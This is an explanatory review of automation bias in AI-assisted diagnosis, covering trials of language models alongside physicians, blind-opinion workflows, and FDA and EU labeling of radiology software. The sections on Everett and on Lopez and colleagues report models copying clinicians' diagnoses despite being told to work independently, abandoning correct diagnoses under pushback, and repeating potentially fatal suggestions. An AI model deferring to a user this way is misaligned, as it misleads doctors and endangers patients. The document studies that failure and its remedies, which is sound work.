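Diagnosing first may not keep doctors from becoming overconfident after they consult a model. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had physicians diagnose rare diseases unaided and then with help. One group could search the internet, and the other could also use RaDaR, a model they built on a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. With help, accuracy was 28% in the internet-only group and 49% in the RaDaR group. But when physicians in the RaDaR group were still wrong, they reported high confidence 66% of the time, compared with 27% in the internet-only group. Chen and colleagues did not separate cases where RaDaR was wrong from those where physicians ignored its correct advice.

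Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning display in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the advice on three of them contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for the advice on each case. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who did not see the display (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

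The result is promising because the traffic light could change colour when the advice was wrong. But planted errors are probably easier for other models to detect than real ones. If ChatGPT gets a case wrong because the presentation is misleading, the other three models may get it wrong too, and the light would be green. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the improvement.

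### When the model repeats the clinician's diagnosis

Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but session transcripts suggested that those answers were still influencing its analysis. This problem with diagnosing first doesn't arise with image software.

To check, the researchers randomly sampled 29 cases from each group and counted how many of the physicians' diagnoses and next steps also appeared in GPT-4's analysis. In the AI-first group, GPT-4 had received only the case, so the overlap there shows how often GPT-4 and a physician would agree independently.

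| | GPT-4 had only the case | GPT-4 also had the physician's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the physician's diagnoses reappeared | 3% | 48% |
| All of the physician's next steps reappeared | 24% | 52% |

The sample is small and covers only two of the six cases, but the gap in diagnoses (one case compared with 14) is too large to dismiss. A language model generates its answer from all the text in the conversation, including any text it has been told to ignore.

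A model's agreement is much weaker evidence if the doctor has already told it which diagnosis they suspect. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 60% chance of pneumonia, and a model names pneumonia as the most likely diagnosis for 80% of patients who have it and 10% of similar patients who don't. If the model works only from the case, its agreement should raise the doctor's estimate to 92%. But suppose the doctor types "I think this is pneumonia", and the model copies that half the time and otherwise works from the case. It then agrees for 90% of patients with pneumonia and 55% of those without, so its agreement should raise the estimate only to 71%. A doctor who doesn't know about the copying will still raise it to 92%. The copying also lowers the chance that the model disagrees when the patient doesn't have pneumonia, from 90% to 45%.

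Copying may also explain part of the gap between the two orders in the trial. Physicians who diagnosed first received a second opinion that partly repeated their own diagnoses, so it gave them less new information.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on a larger scale, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of 21 versions. Each version analysed each case 20 times under each of three conditions: the case alone, the case with an expert's differential diagnosis and next steps, and the case with a flawed set. The flawed set left out the correct diagnosis and included next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose, some of them dangerous. The models received the same instruction to work independently as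 in the earlier trial.

Models given the expert's list included the correct diagnosis 20 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain must come from copying, because the correct diagnosis was on the list. Models given the flawed list included it 5 percentage points less often, although the list contained no evidence against it. They sometimes dropped a correct diagnosis they would have found without the list, because the clinician had not mentioned it.

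Lopez and colleagues also tested what happens when a simulated clinician disputes a model's final diagnosis. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had been wrong and for an incorrect one if it had been right.

| Model | Change in finding the correct diagnosis, given the flawed list | Switched from wrong to right after a correct argument | Switched from right to wrong after an incorrect argument |
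|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 points | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 80B, no reasoning | −11.7 points | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | −10.4 points | 86% | 46% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | −3.9 points | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 points | 26–28% | 6–7% |

The last two columns correspond to RAIR and to one minus RSR, with the model taking the advice. GPT-4o switches to the doctor's diagnosis almost every time, so a doctor who persuades it learns almost nothing about who is right. GPT-5 with reasoning seldom switches, even when the doctor is right. Gemini 3 Pro was the least affected by the flawed list, with practically no loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct diagnosis more often when the clinician gave no reasons (74%) than when the clinician gave some (43%).

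The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Of the next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o included 78% in at least one of its 20 analyses, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

Telling the model that the clinician is unsure helps. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the clinician was not confident, GPT-5 without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash again gave the correct diagnoses that the flawed list had made them miss, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than it had with the case alone. The models still benefited from the expert's list. Such a sentence is easy to add to any prompt, but it didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps.

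Another remedy is to run the same request many times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. On average across the 21 versions, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that remained from 32% to 5%, but it kept only 73% of the helpful ones.

### Two blind opinions and a comparison

If the clinician reads the model's answer first, the clinician may anchor on it. If the model receives the clinician's answer first, the model may copy it. Both problems go away if neither has the other's answer until both have finished:

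1. The clinician records a diagnosis, and the software stores it without passing it to the model.
2. The model analyses the case in a separate session.
3. The software shows the two answers side by side.
4. The clinician keeps or revises the first answer, and both original answers stay on record.

The clinician and the model can finish in either order, as long as neither influences the other's diagnosis. For models that are easily swayed by the user's input, Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow, in which the clinician gets the model's differential diagnosis before typing in their own reasoning. This keeps the model's list independent, but the list can then influence a clinician who reads it before committing to a diagnosis. The software can solve this by hiding the list until the clinician has committed to one.

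If a language model writes the comparison in step 3, its input includes both answers and it may favour the clinician's. Lopez and colleagues warn that anchoring can return whenever a system combines human and AI reasoning. A simpler program could instead highlight the diagnoses that appear on only one list. These are the useful ones, because either the clinician or the model left them out.

No trial seems to have tested this whole design. Everett and colleagues intended a very similar one, but GPT-4 received the physician's answers in their AI-second group, and the physician received GPT-4's answers in their AI-first group.

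*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test of this approach. Ninety-seven doctors, most of them kidney specialists, worked on difficult kidney cases. Tundra Space's summary of the trial's registration, *Reasoning Enhancement With Feedback From a Generative AI in Nephrology (REFINe)*, describes the procedure. Participants suggested up to three diagnoses, and those in the AI group then saw GPT-5's suggestion and decided whether to change their answer. The suggestion was fixed in advance, so nothing a participant wrote could influence it.

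Participants included the correct diagnosis in 37.2% of cases without AI and in 57.5% after seeing GPT-5's suggestion. GPT-5 alone included it in 77.1%. Participants were wrong at first in 178 responses where GPT-5 was right, and they corrected 85 of them, a RAIR of 48%. They therefore missed about half of the corrections GPT-5 offered, a drawback similar to the one radiologists faced when they read first in some imaging experiments.

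Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. This is the best evidence so far that recording a first diagnosis protects doctors from a language model's errors. It is weaker than it looks because the 69 appear to include every correct first answer, even those where GPT-5 was also right and could not have misled anyone. GPT-5 may have contradicted only a few correct answers, and without that number RSR is unknown. The study also had no group that saw GPT-5's suggestion first.

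Before consulting the model, the AI group gave correct first answers only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. Participants may have made less effort because they knew that help was coming, which is also a concern with radiologists who know that a safety-net check will follow. Chance or the AI group's lesser experience (a median of 10 years, compared with 15) could also have contributed. If reduced effort was the reason, a first diagnosis offers less protection than it seems to, because a doctor who has barely thought about a case has little reason to reject a wrong suggestion.

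In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians also answered first and then saw the output of OpenAI's o1. When that output was biased, their second answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't help. This result groups physicians who kept a correct diagnosis with those who abandoned one, so it gives little evidence of how well answering first protected them from the biased output.

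Experiments without clinicians provide some evidence that separate opinions are valuable. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), single models included the correct diagnosis in their top five for 59% of cases on average. Combining separate lists from two models raised this to 69%, and from three models to 75%. GPT-4 was the best single model, but combining lists helped even without it. The gain depends on the models leaving out different diagnoses, and a model that copies a clinician's list will tend to leave out the same ones as the clinician.

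Even in a separate session, a model is only as independent as the case description it receives. The physicians in most of these trials worked from a fixed text, but in a clinic the doctor chooses what to ask and what to write down. A doctor who suspects heart failure will ask about swollen ankles and may never ask about a recent long flight. The description then gives no reason to consider a blood clot in the lung, and the model's agreement with the doctor will look like confirmation.

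Letting the model question the patient would avoid this. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 with eight physicians. Each model consulted with simulated patients and chose its own questions, while the physicians worked separately and did not see the models' conclusions. A trial could collect two blind opinions in the same way, then show each physician the model's diagnosis, with errors planted in some cases.

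## Intended-use labels: second-read, concurrent and autonomous devices

A device's intended-use statement specifies who may use it, for what purpose and often at what point in the reading. Researchers decide when clinicians see the AI's output in a trial, but in a hospital this statement may be the only written rule. The manufacturer drafts it, the regulator decides whether the evidence supports it, and the manufacturer may then market the device only for that use. US law generally lets doctors use a cleared device in other ways, so a label that prescribes an independent first read doesn't guarantee that they will do one.

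### Five US device types

The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines four types of radiology software that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews. A fifth type, for eye disease, appears under *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*.

| Device type | What the software shows, and to whom | When | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection aid (CADe) | Marks on the image, to the clinician reading it | During or after the first read, depending on the label | Clinicians read better with it |
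| Diagnosis aid (CADx) | Information about how suspicious a lesion is, to the clinician | Depends on the label | Clinicians read better with it, plus the software's own accuracy |
| Combined aid (CADe/x) | Marks and an assessment, to the clinician | Depends on the label | Clinicians read better with it, plus the software's own accuracy |
| Triage and notification | An alert about an urgent scan, to a list of clinicians | Before the read | Effective triage, such as a shorter wait for urgent scans, plus the software's own accuracy |
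| Retinal diagnosis | A screening result, to the clinic that took the photographs | Without a specialist's read | The software's own accuracy, plus a test of the training for its users |

The regulations don't favour any reading order. For the first three types, the manufacturer must describe the "intended reading protocol" on the label and show that clinicians perform better when they follow the instructions. Testing for detection and combined aids can include software-only tests and side-by-side comparisons as well as reader studies, so a new device doesn't necessarily undergo a new reader study.

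Triage software is not allowed to mark a location on the image, and FDA's product listing bars it from giving any information from its analysis beyond the triage and the alert. But a radiologist who opens a scan because of an alert already knows that the AI found something. A scan that arrives without an alert may seem safer than it is, like an unmarked mammogram. Manufacturers have to show that triage works, but the regulation does not require them to test whether clinicians miss more when the software fails to send an alert.

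The software also may not remove cases from the reading queue, so an American hospital could not use a device in this category to dismiss low-scoring mammograms without a human reader, the approach used in the two-threshold simulations.

Retinal software can work without a human reader. IDx-DR, which FDA (2021) cleared under the retinal regulation, checks photographs for diabetic eye disease. Staff at a primary-care clinic take the photographs, and the software recommends whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The staff usually can't read the photographs themselves, so the AI can't distort an expert's judgement, but nobody is there to catch its mistakes. The label must warn that the result is only a screening diagnosis and that patients need to be told to get follow-up care.

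### From second read to concurrent reading

The FDA approved the first mammography CAD system, the ImageChecker M1000, in June 1998. According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, it was meant to reduce "observational oversights", the cancers a radiologist fails to notice. Hologic's manual for a later version keeps the original wording that the software brings regions "to the attention of the radiologist after the initial reading has been completed".

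The FDA described the same sequence for a version that looked for lung nodules on CT scans: the radiologist reviewed the scan, the software highlighted nodules that might have been missed, and the radiologist looked again. According to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, the first diagnosis aid was QuantX, which the FDA authorised for breast MRI in July 2017. It was also a second reader.

Second-read use adds a step, which is a bigger drawback in examinations with many images. The first concurrent devices were for three-dimensional breast imaging, and their manufacturers promised that they would save time. In November 2016, FDA (2016) approved QVCAD for automated breast ultrasound "as an aid to the reader during screening procedures". According to a company announcement in Imaging Technology News (2016), it was the first CAD system with this type of FDA approval for concurrent reading and was designed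 to shorten reading while preserving accuracy.

PowerLook Tomo Detection followed in March 2017, for tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of image slices. According to its label in FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2017), the software is "intended to be used concurrently by radiologists while reading GE Senoclaire breast tomosynthesis exams". PowerLook finds up to five suspicious areas in each stack and blends them into a two-dimensional overview image, from which the radiologist can jump to the slice that contains each finding. The manufacturer, iCAD, set the limit at five because radiologists who tried a prototype felt that more would be distracting.

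The second version, cleared in December 2018, also detects calcifications and shows scores for each finding and for the whole case. Innolitics, which republishes FDA records, lists it as a combined aid that is still for concurrent use. So within 20 years, software for the same basic task had gone from being used after a reader finished a reading to being used during it.

Some devices still carry second-read labels. FDA's record for VisiRad XR, which looks for lung nodules on chest X-rays, describes the device's findings as "an aid only after the physician has performed an initial interpretation".

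### What each claim requires from a reader study

FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on reader studies for detection aids, recommends that the reading order in the study match the order on the label.

In a study of a second-read device, each reader interprets a case without AI and then immediately sees the AI's output. The study compares the reader's answers before and after seeing it. In a study of a concurrent device, readers interpret the same cases in two sessions at least four weeks apart. Half of the cases come with AI in the first session and the other half in the second, so that any difference between the sessions cancels out.

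The FDA warns that the second-read design can exaggerate the AI's benefit. Readers get extra time with each case when the AI's output appears, and they may flag too little on the first read because they know they will get a second. The FDA suggests ending a random share of the cases after the first read and telling the reader only at that point. The concurrent design avoids both problems, but the same person reads a little differently from day to day, which makes the AI's effect harder to measure.

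A device can be labeled for concurrent use without evidence that it makes readers more accurate. In the main PowerLook study, 20 radiologists read 240 cases, 61 of them with cancer. iCAD had to show that the radiologists read faster with the software and that their AUC did not fall by 0.05 or more. Reading time dropped by 29%, about 20 seconds per case. Average AUC was 0.850 with the software and 0.841 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. FDA noted that the analysis did not penalize fast readings that were wrong. The radiologists also knew that they were being timed and that the software was supposed to save time, which may have encouraged them to hurry when they used it.

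The current regulations for detection and combined aids, which date from 2020 and 2025, require evidence of improved reader performance. A study that showed only equal accuracy and faster reading would not seem to meet that requirement as worded.

### Missing results for AI-wrong cases

Neither kind of reader study has to report separately on cases the AI got wrong. In its guidance, FDA asks for overall results and a breakdown by factors such as lesion type, lesion size and scanner. The examples don't include whether the software was right, although that probably affects readers more than the make of scanner does.

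The guidance also advises manufacturers not to enrich a study with cases chosen for how the software performed on them. This makes sense for estimating an average effect, because too many of the software's errors would make the software look worse than it is. But it leaves few cases in which the AI was wrong to analyse. The British eye-tracking study included many AI errors, so it would be a poor model for an FDA submission, though it is far more informative about automation bias.

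Both designs collect the necessary data, since every reader judges every case with and without AI. Manufacturers could use these judgments to calculate b, the help when the AI is right, and h, the harm when it is wrong. The estimates of h would be rough, but a hospital would still know if the harm was large.

The PowerLook summary contains part of this analysis. The first version of the software could not detect calcifications, so it was certain to miss the 13 of 61 cancers that appeared only as calcifications. Radiologists' sensitivity for these 13 cancers was 88.1% without the software and 87.3% with it, a difference of about two readings out of 260. For the other 48 cancers, sensitivity rose from 83.7% to 87.1% with the software.

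This loss is far smaller than the British readers' loss on cancers that their software had missed. One likely reason is that the radiologists knew the software ignored calcifications, so they looked for them themselves. PowerLook also highlights something in almost every healthy breast, so its overview image almost never looks like an all-clear. If the first explanation is right, a gap that radiologists know about is much safer than an unpredictable miss. The second version of PowerLook may therefore have made calcifications riskier in one respect, because radiologists have less reason to search for the ones it misses now that it looks for them.

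Unpredictable misses are more worrying, and the summary has no reader results for them. In a software-only test on what appears to be the same set of cancers, PowerLook missed four of the 48 it was designed to find. Even with 20 readers, four cancers would give only a rough estimate of how readers perform when the software misses unpredictably.

The FDA warns in its summary that users "may rely too heavily on the absence of CAD findings", but it considers the risk mitigated because the radiologist always makes the final decision. This is a weak safeguard, because clinicians also made the final decision in the experiments where wrong AI output led them to make errors.

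### US changes in 2025 and 2026

In 2020, the FDA moved detection aids for mammography and some other images out of the highest-risk class of devices (FDA, 2020). Most now reach the market through a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. One commenter on the 2020 change wanted manufacturers to collect data after a device goes on sale, but the regulation's special requirements for detection aids do not include this.

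The imaging company Harrison.ai then petitioned the FDA to go further and exempt all four radiology types from this review under certain conditions. The FDA refused in April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition.

The petition argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made a device less safe. The FDA replied that nobody may know the correct diagnosis until after the AI has contributed to a wrong one. With a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The FDA's argument is good, but it also undermines the agency's 2017 reassurance that the radiologist's final decision mitigates the risk.

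The FDA also pointed out that over several years it had put on hold every application it later cleared under one CAD product code, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or results. The testing of PowerLook had similar problems. iCAD had excluded 50 cases because its reference radiologist disagreed with the hospital's assessment, and many benign cases lacked a year of follow-up. The FDA wrote that these and other limitations would have prevented approval if iCAD had not done further analyses.

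As an alternative to exemption, the FDA recommended predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer gets approval in advance for specified updates. These plans make it easier to improve software, but radiologists who are used to the old version may not notice that the software's errors have changed. A June 2026 regulation for software that measures structures in images requires manufacturers with such a plan to provide a version history and explain how they will inform users. The regulation requires tests of the updated software but not of how readers respond to it.

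The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support matters more for language models. Under a 2016 law, some software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device, provided it doesn't analyse medical images and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. A program that suggests diagnoses from written notes may therefore need no clearance, and would then have no FDA-reviewed label specifying whether doctors should make their own diagnosis before seeing its suggestions.

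The 2022 version of this guidance classified software that gave a single specific answer as a device, partly because of automation bias. A revision in January 2026 relaxed this for cases where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. It isn't clear that a list is safer than a single answer, since in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, a list of possible diagnoses made physicians more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

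Software that drafts whole reports may be the next test for these labels. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes Aidoc's First Read, which writes preliminary reports on chest X-rays. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the same status for a similar product in November. The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA during development and faster review, but does not permit it to sell the product. A radiologist who reads the draft before looking at the X-ray starts from a full interpretation, which will omit any finding the AI missed. The label could require radiologists to record their own findings first, but that would lose much of the time the draft saves.

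### Europe: intended purpose and autonomous reports

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, a device's "intended purpose" is the use that the manufacturer describes in its label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. For most diagnostic software, an independent certification body has to review the evidence before the device can carry the CE mark and go on sale. The risk class depends mainly on how much harm a wrong decision could do. The regulation has no separate categories for second readers, concurrent aids and autonomous devices, so the intended purpose has to specify which of these a device is.

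European manufacturers have used this system to get approval for radiology software that works without a human reader. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received a CE mark for ChestLink, which issues final reports on chest X-rays that it confidently classifies as normal. Radiologists read the rest. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that Vara received certification in September 2026 to report normal breast-screening examinations autonomously in 32 European countries.

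Vara also made the software that tagged mammograms as "normal" in the PRAIM study. If the autonomous version sorts mammograms the same way, the detection rates in PRAIM imply that for every 100,000 normal reports, it would miss a cancer that radiologists would have found in between 13 and 23 women. A country whose screening rules require human readers would still have to change those rules before using the software autonomously.

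Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI, which includes most diagnostic software, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the AI's output, and to disregard or override that output. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. Article 14 does not yet bind device manufacturers under either date.

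Awareness alone will probably do little, since wrong AI output still misled trained users in the throat-biopsy experiment and the trial in Pakistan. Article 14 covers the design of the system, so a manufacturer could also comply by building in a locked first read, but the article doesn't require one. The meaning of effective oversight is less obvious for an autonomous device when nobody looks at individual cases.

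### What happened to CAD in American practice

*R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*, a Gray Sheet article on the FDA advisory panel's review, quotes an FDA medical officer's estimate that the ImageChecker could identify 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms for further review.

In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) analysed 429,345 mammograms from ordinary practice at 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities began using computer-aided detection (CAD) during that time.

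| The seven facilities | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The fall in specificity meant about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. The rise in sensitivity could have been due to chance. Seven facilities are a small sample, and some radiologists were still learning to use the software.

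In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Lehman, Wellman and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer digital equipment. The study covered 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. Specificity was about 91.5% in both groups, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in each.

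For the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53). At that ratio, a radiologist who finds 87% of cancers without CAD would find about 78% with it. The confidence interval ran from 0.29 to 0.97, so the true effect could be much smaller. The mammograms were also not randomly assigned to be read with or without CAD.

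If radiologists follow a second-read label, CAD should rarely lower sensitivity, because they record their own findings before they see any marks. If the drop in the Lehman study is real, some radiologists were probably looking at the marks too early, searching less carefully because a check would follow, or dismissing their own findings when no mark appeared. Neither study observed how radiologists read, so the studies can't show which of these happened. The studies also did not separate the cancers the software marked from those it missed.

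These results no longer reflect the accuracy of current software, which raises far fewer false alarms. How people use the software is still an open question, and there is little direct evidence on whether radiologists kept to the second-read order. The GPT-4 trial by Everett and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. A few physicians in that trial departed from the diagnose-first procedure despite explicit instructions, and a radiologist with a long worklist and no observer has more reason to skip a step than they did.

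### What software can enforce

A second-read label depends on the radiologist's cooperation, but software can enforce the order by locking the first read before it shows the AI output. It can also record the time of each step, so a hospital can check whether radiologists follow the label.

Software can hide its marks until the radiologist enters a first reading, but it cannot make the radiologist search the image. A radiologist in a hurry can enter "normal" after two seconds to unlock the marks. Timestamps would show this habit, but if a hospital uses them to discipline radiologists, they may only learn to wait longer before clicking.

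The AI company also doesn't always control the screen, because hospitals often display AI results in another company's image viewer. That viewer may show the results at a different point in the reading than the label specifies. In Copenhagen, for example, a radiologist who skips to the end of the examination can see the AI's result immediately. A lock that prevents this has to be in the viewer, and a manufacturer that sells only the AI may not be able to put it there.

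Combining devices can also defeat a lock. Suppose a hospital uses triage software that sends an alert about a possible lung nodule. It also uses another company's second-read detection aid, which hides its marks until the radiologist has finished the first read. Both devices comply with their labels, but the radiologist has already learned from the alert that an AI found something. The hospital would have to send the alert to someone else or accept that the first read is no longer independent.

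A regulator could clear a second-read claim only for software that hides its output until the reader saves a first answer. The manufacturer would then test the same workflow that hospitals would use. In FDA's recommended reader study for second-read devices, readers must finish an unaided interpretation before the output appears, but after clearance, the label may be the only thing that requires this order.
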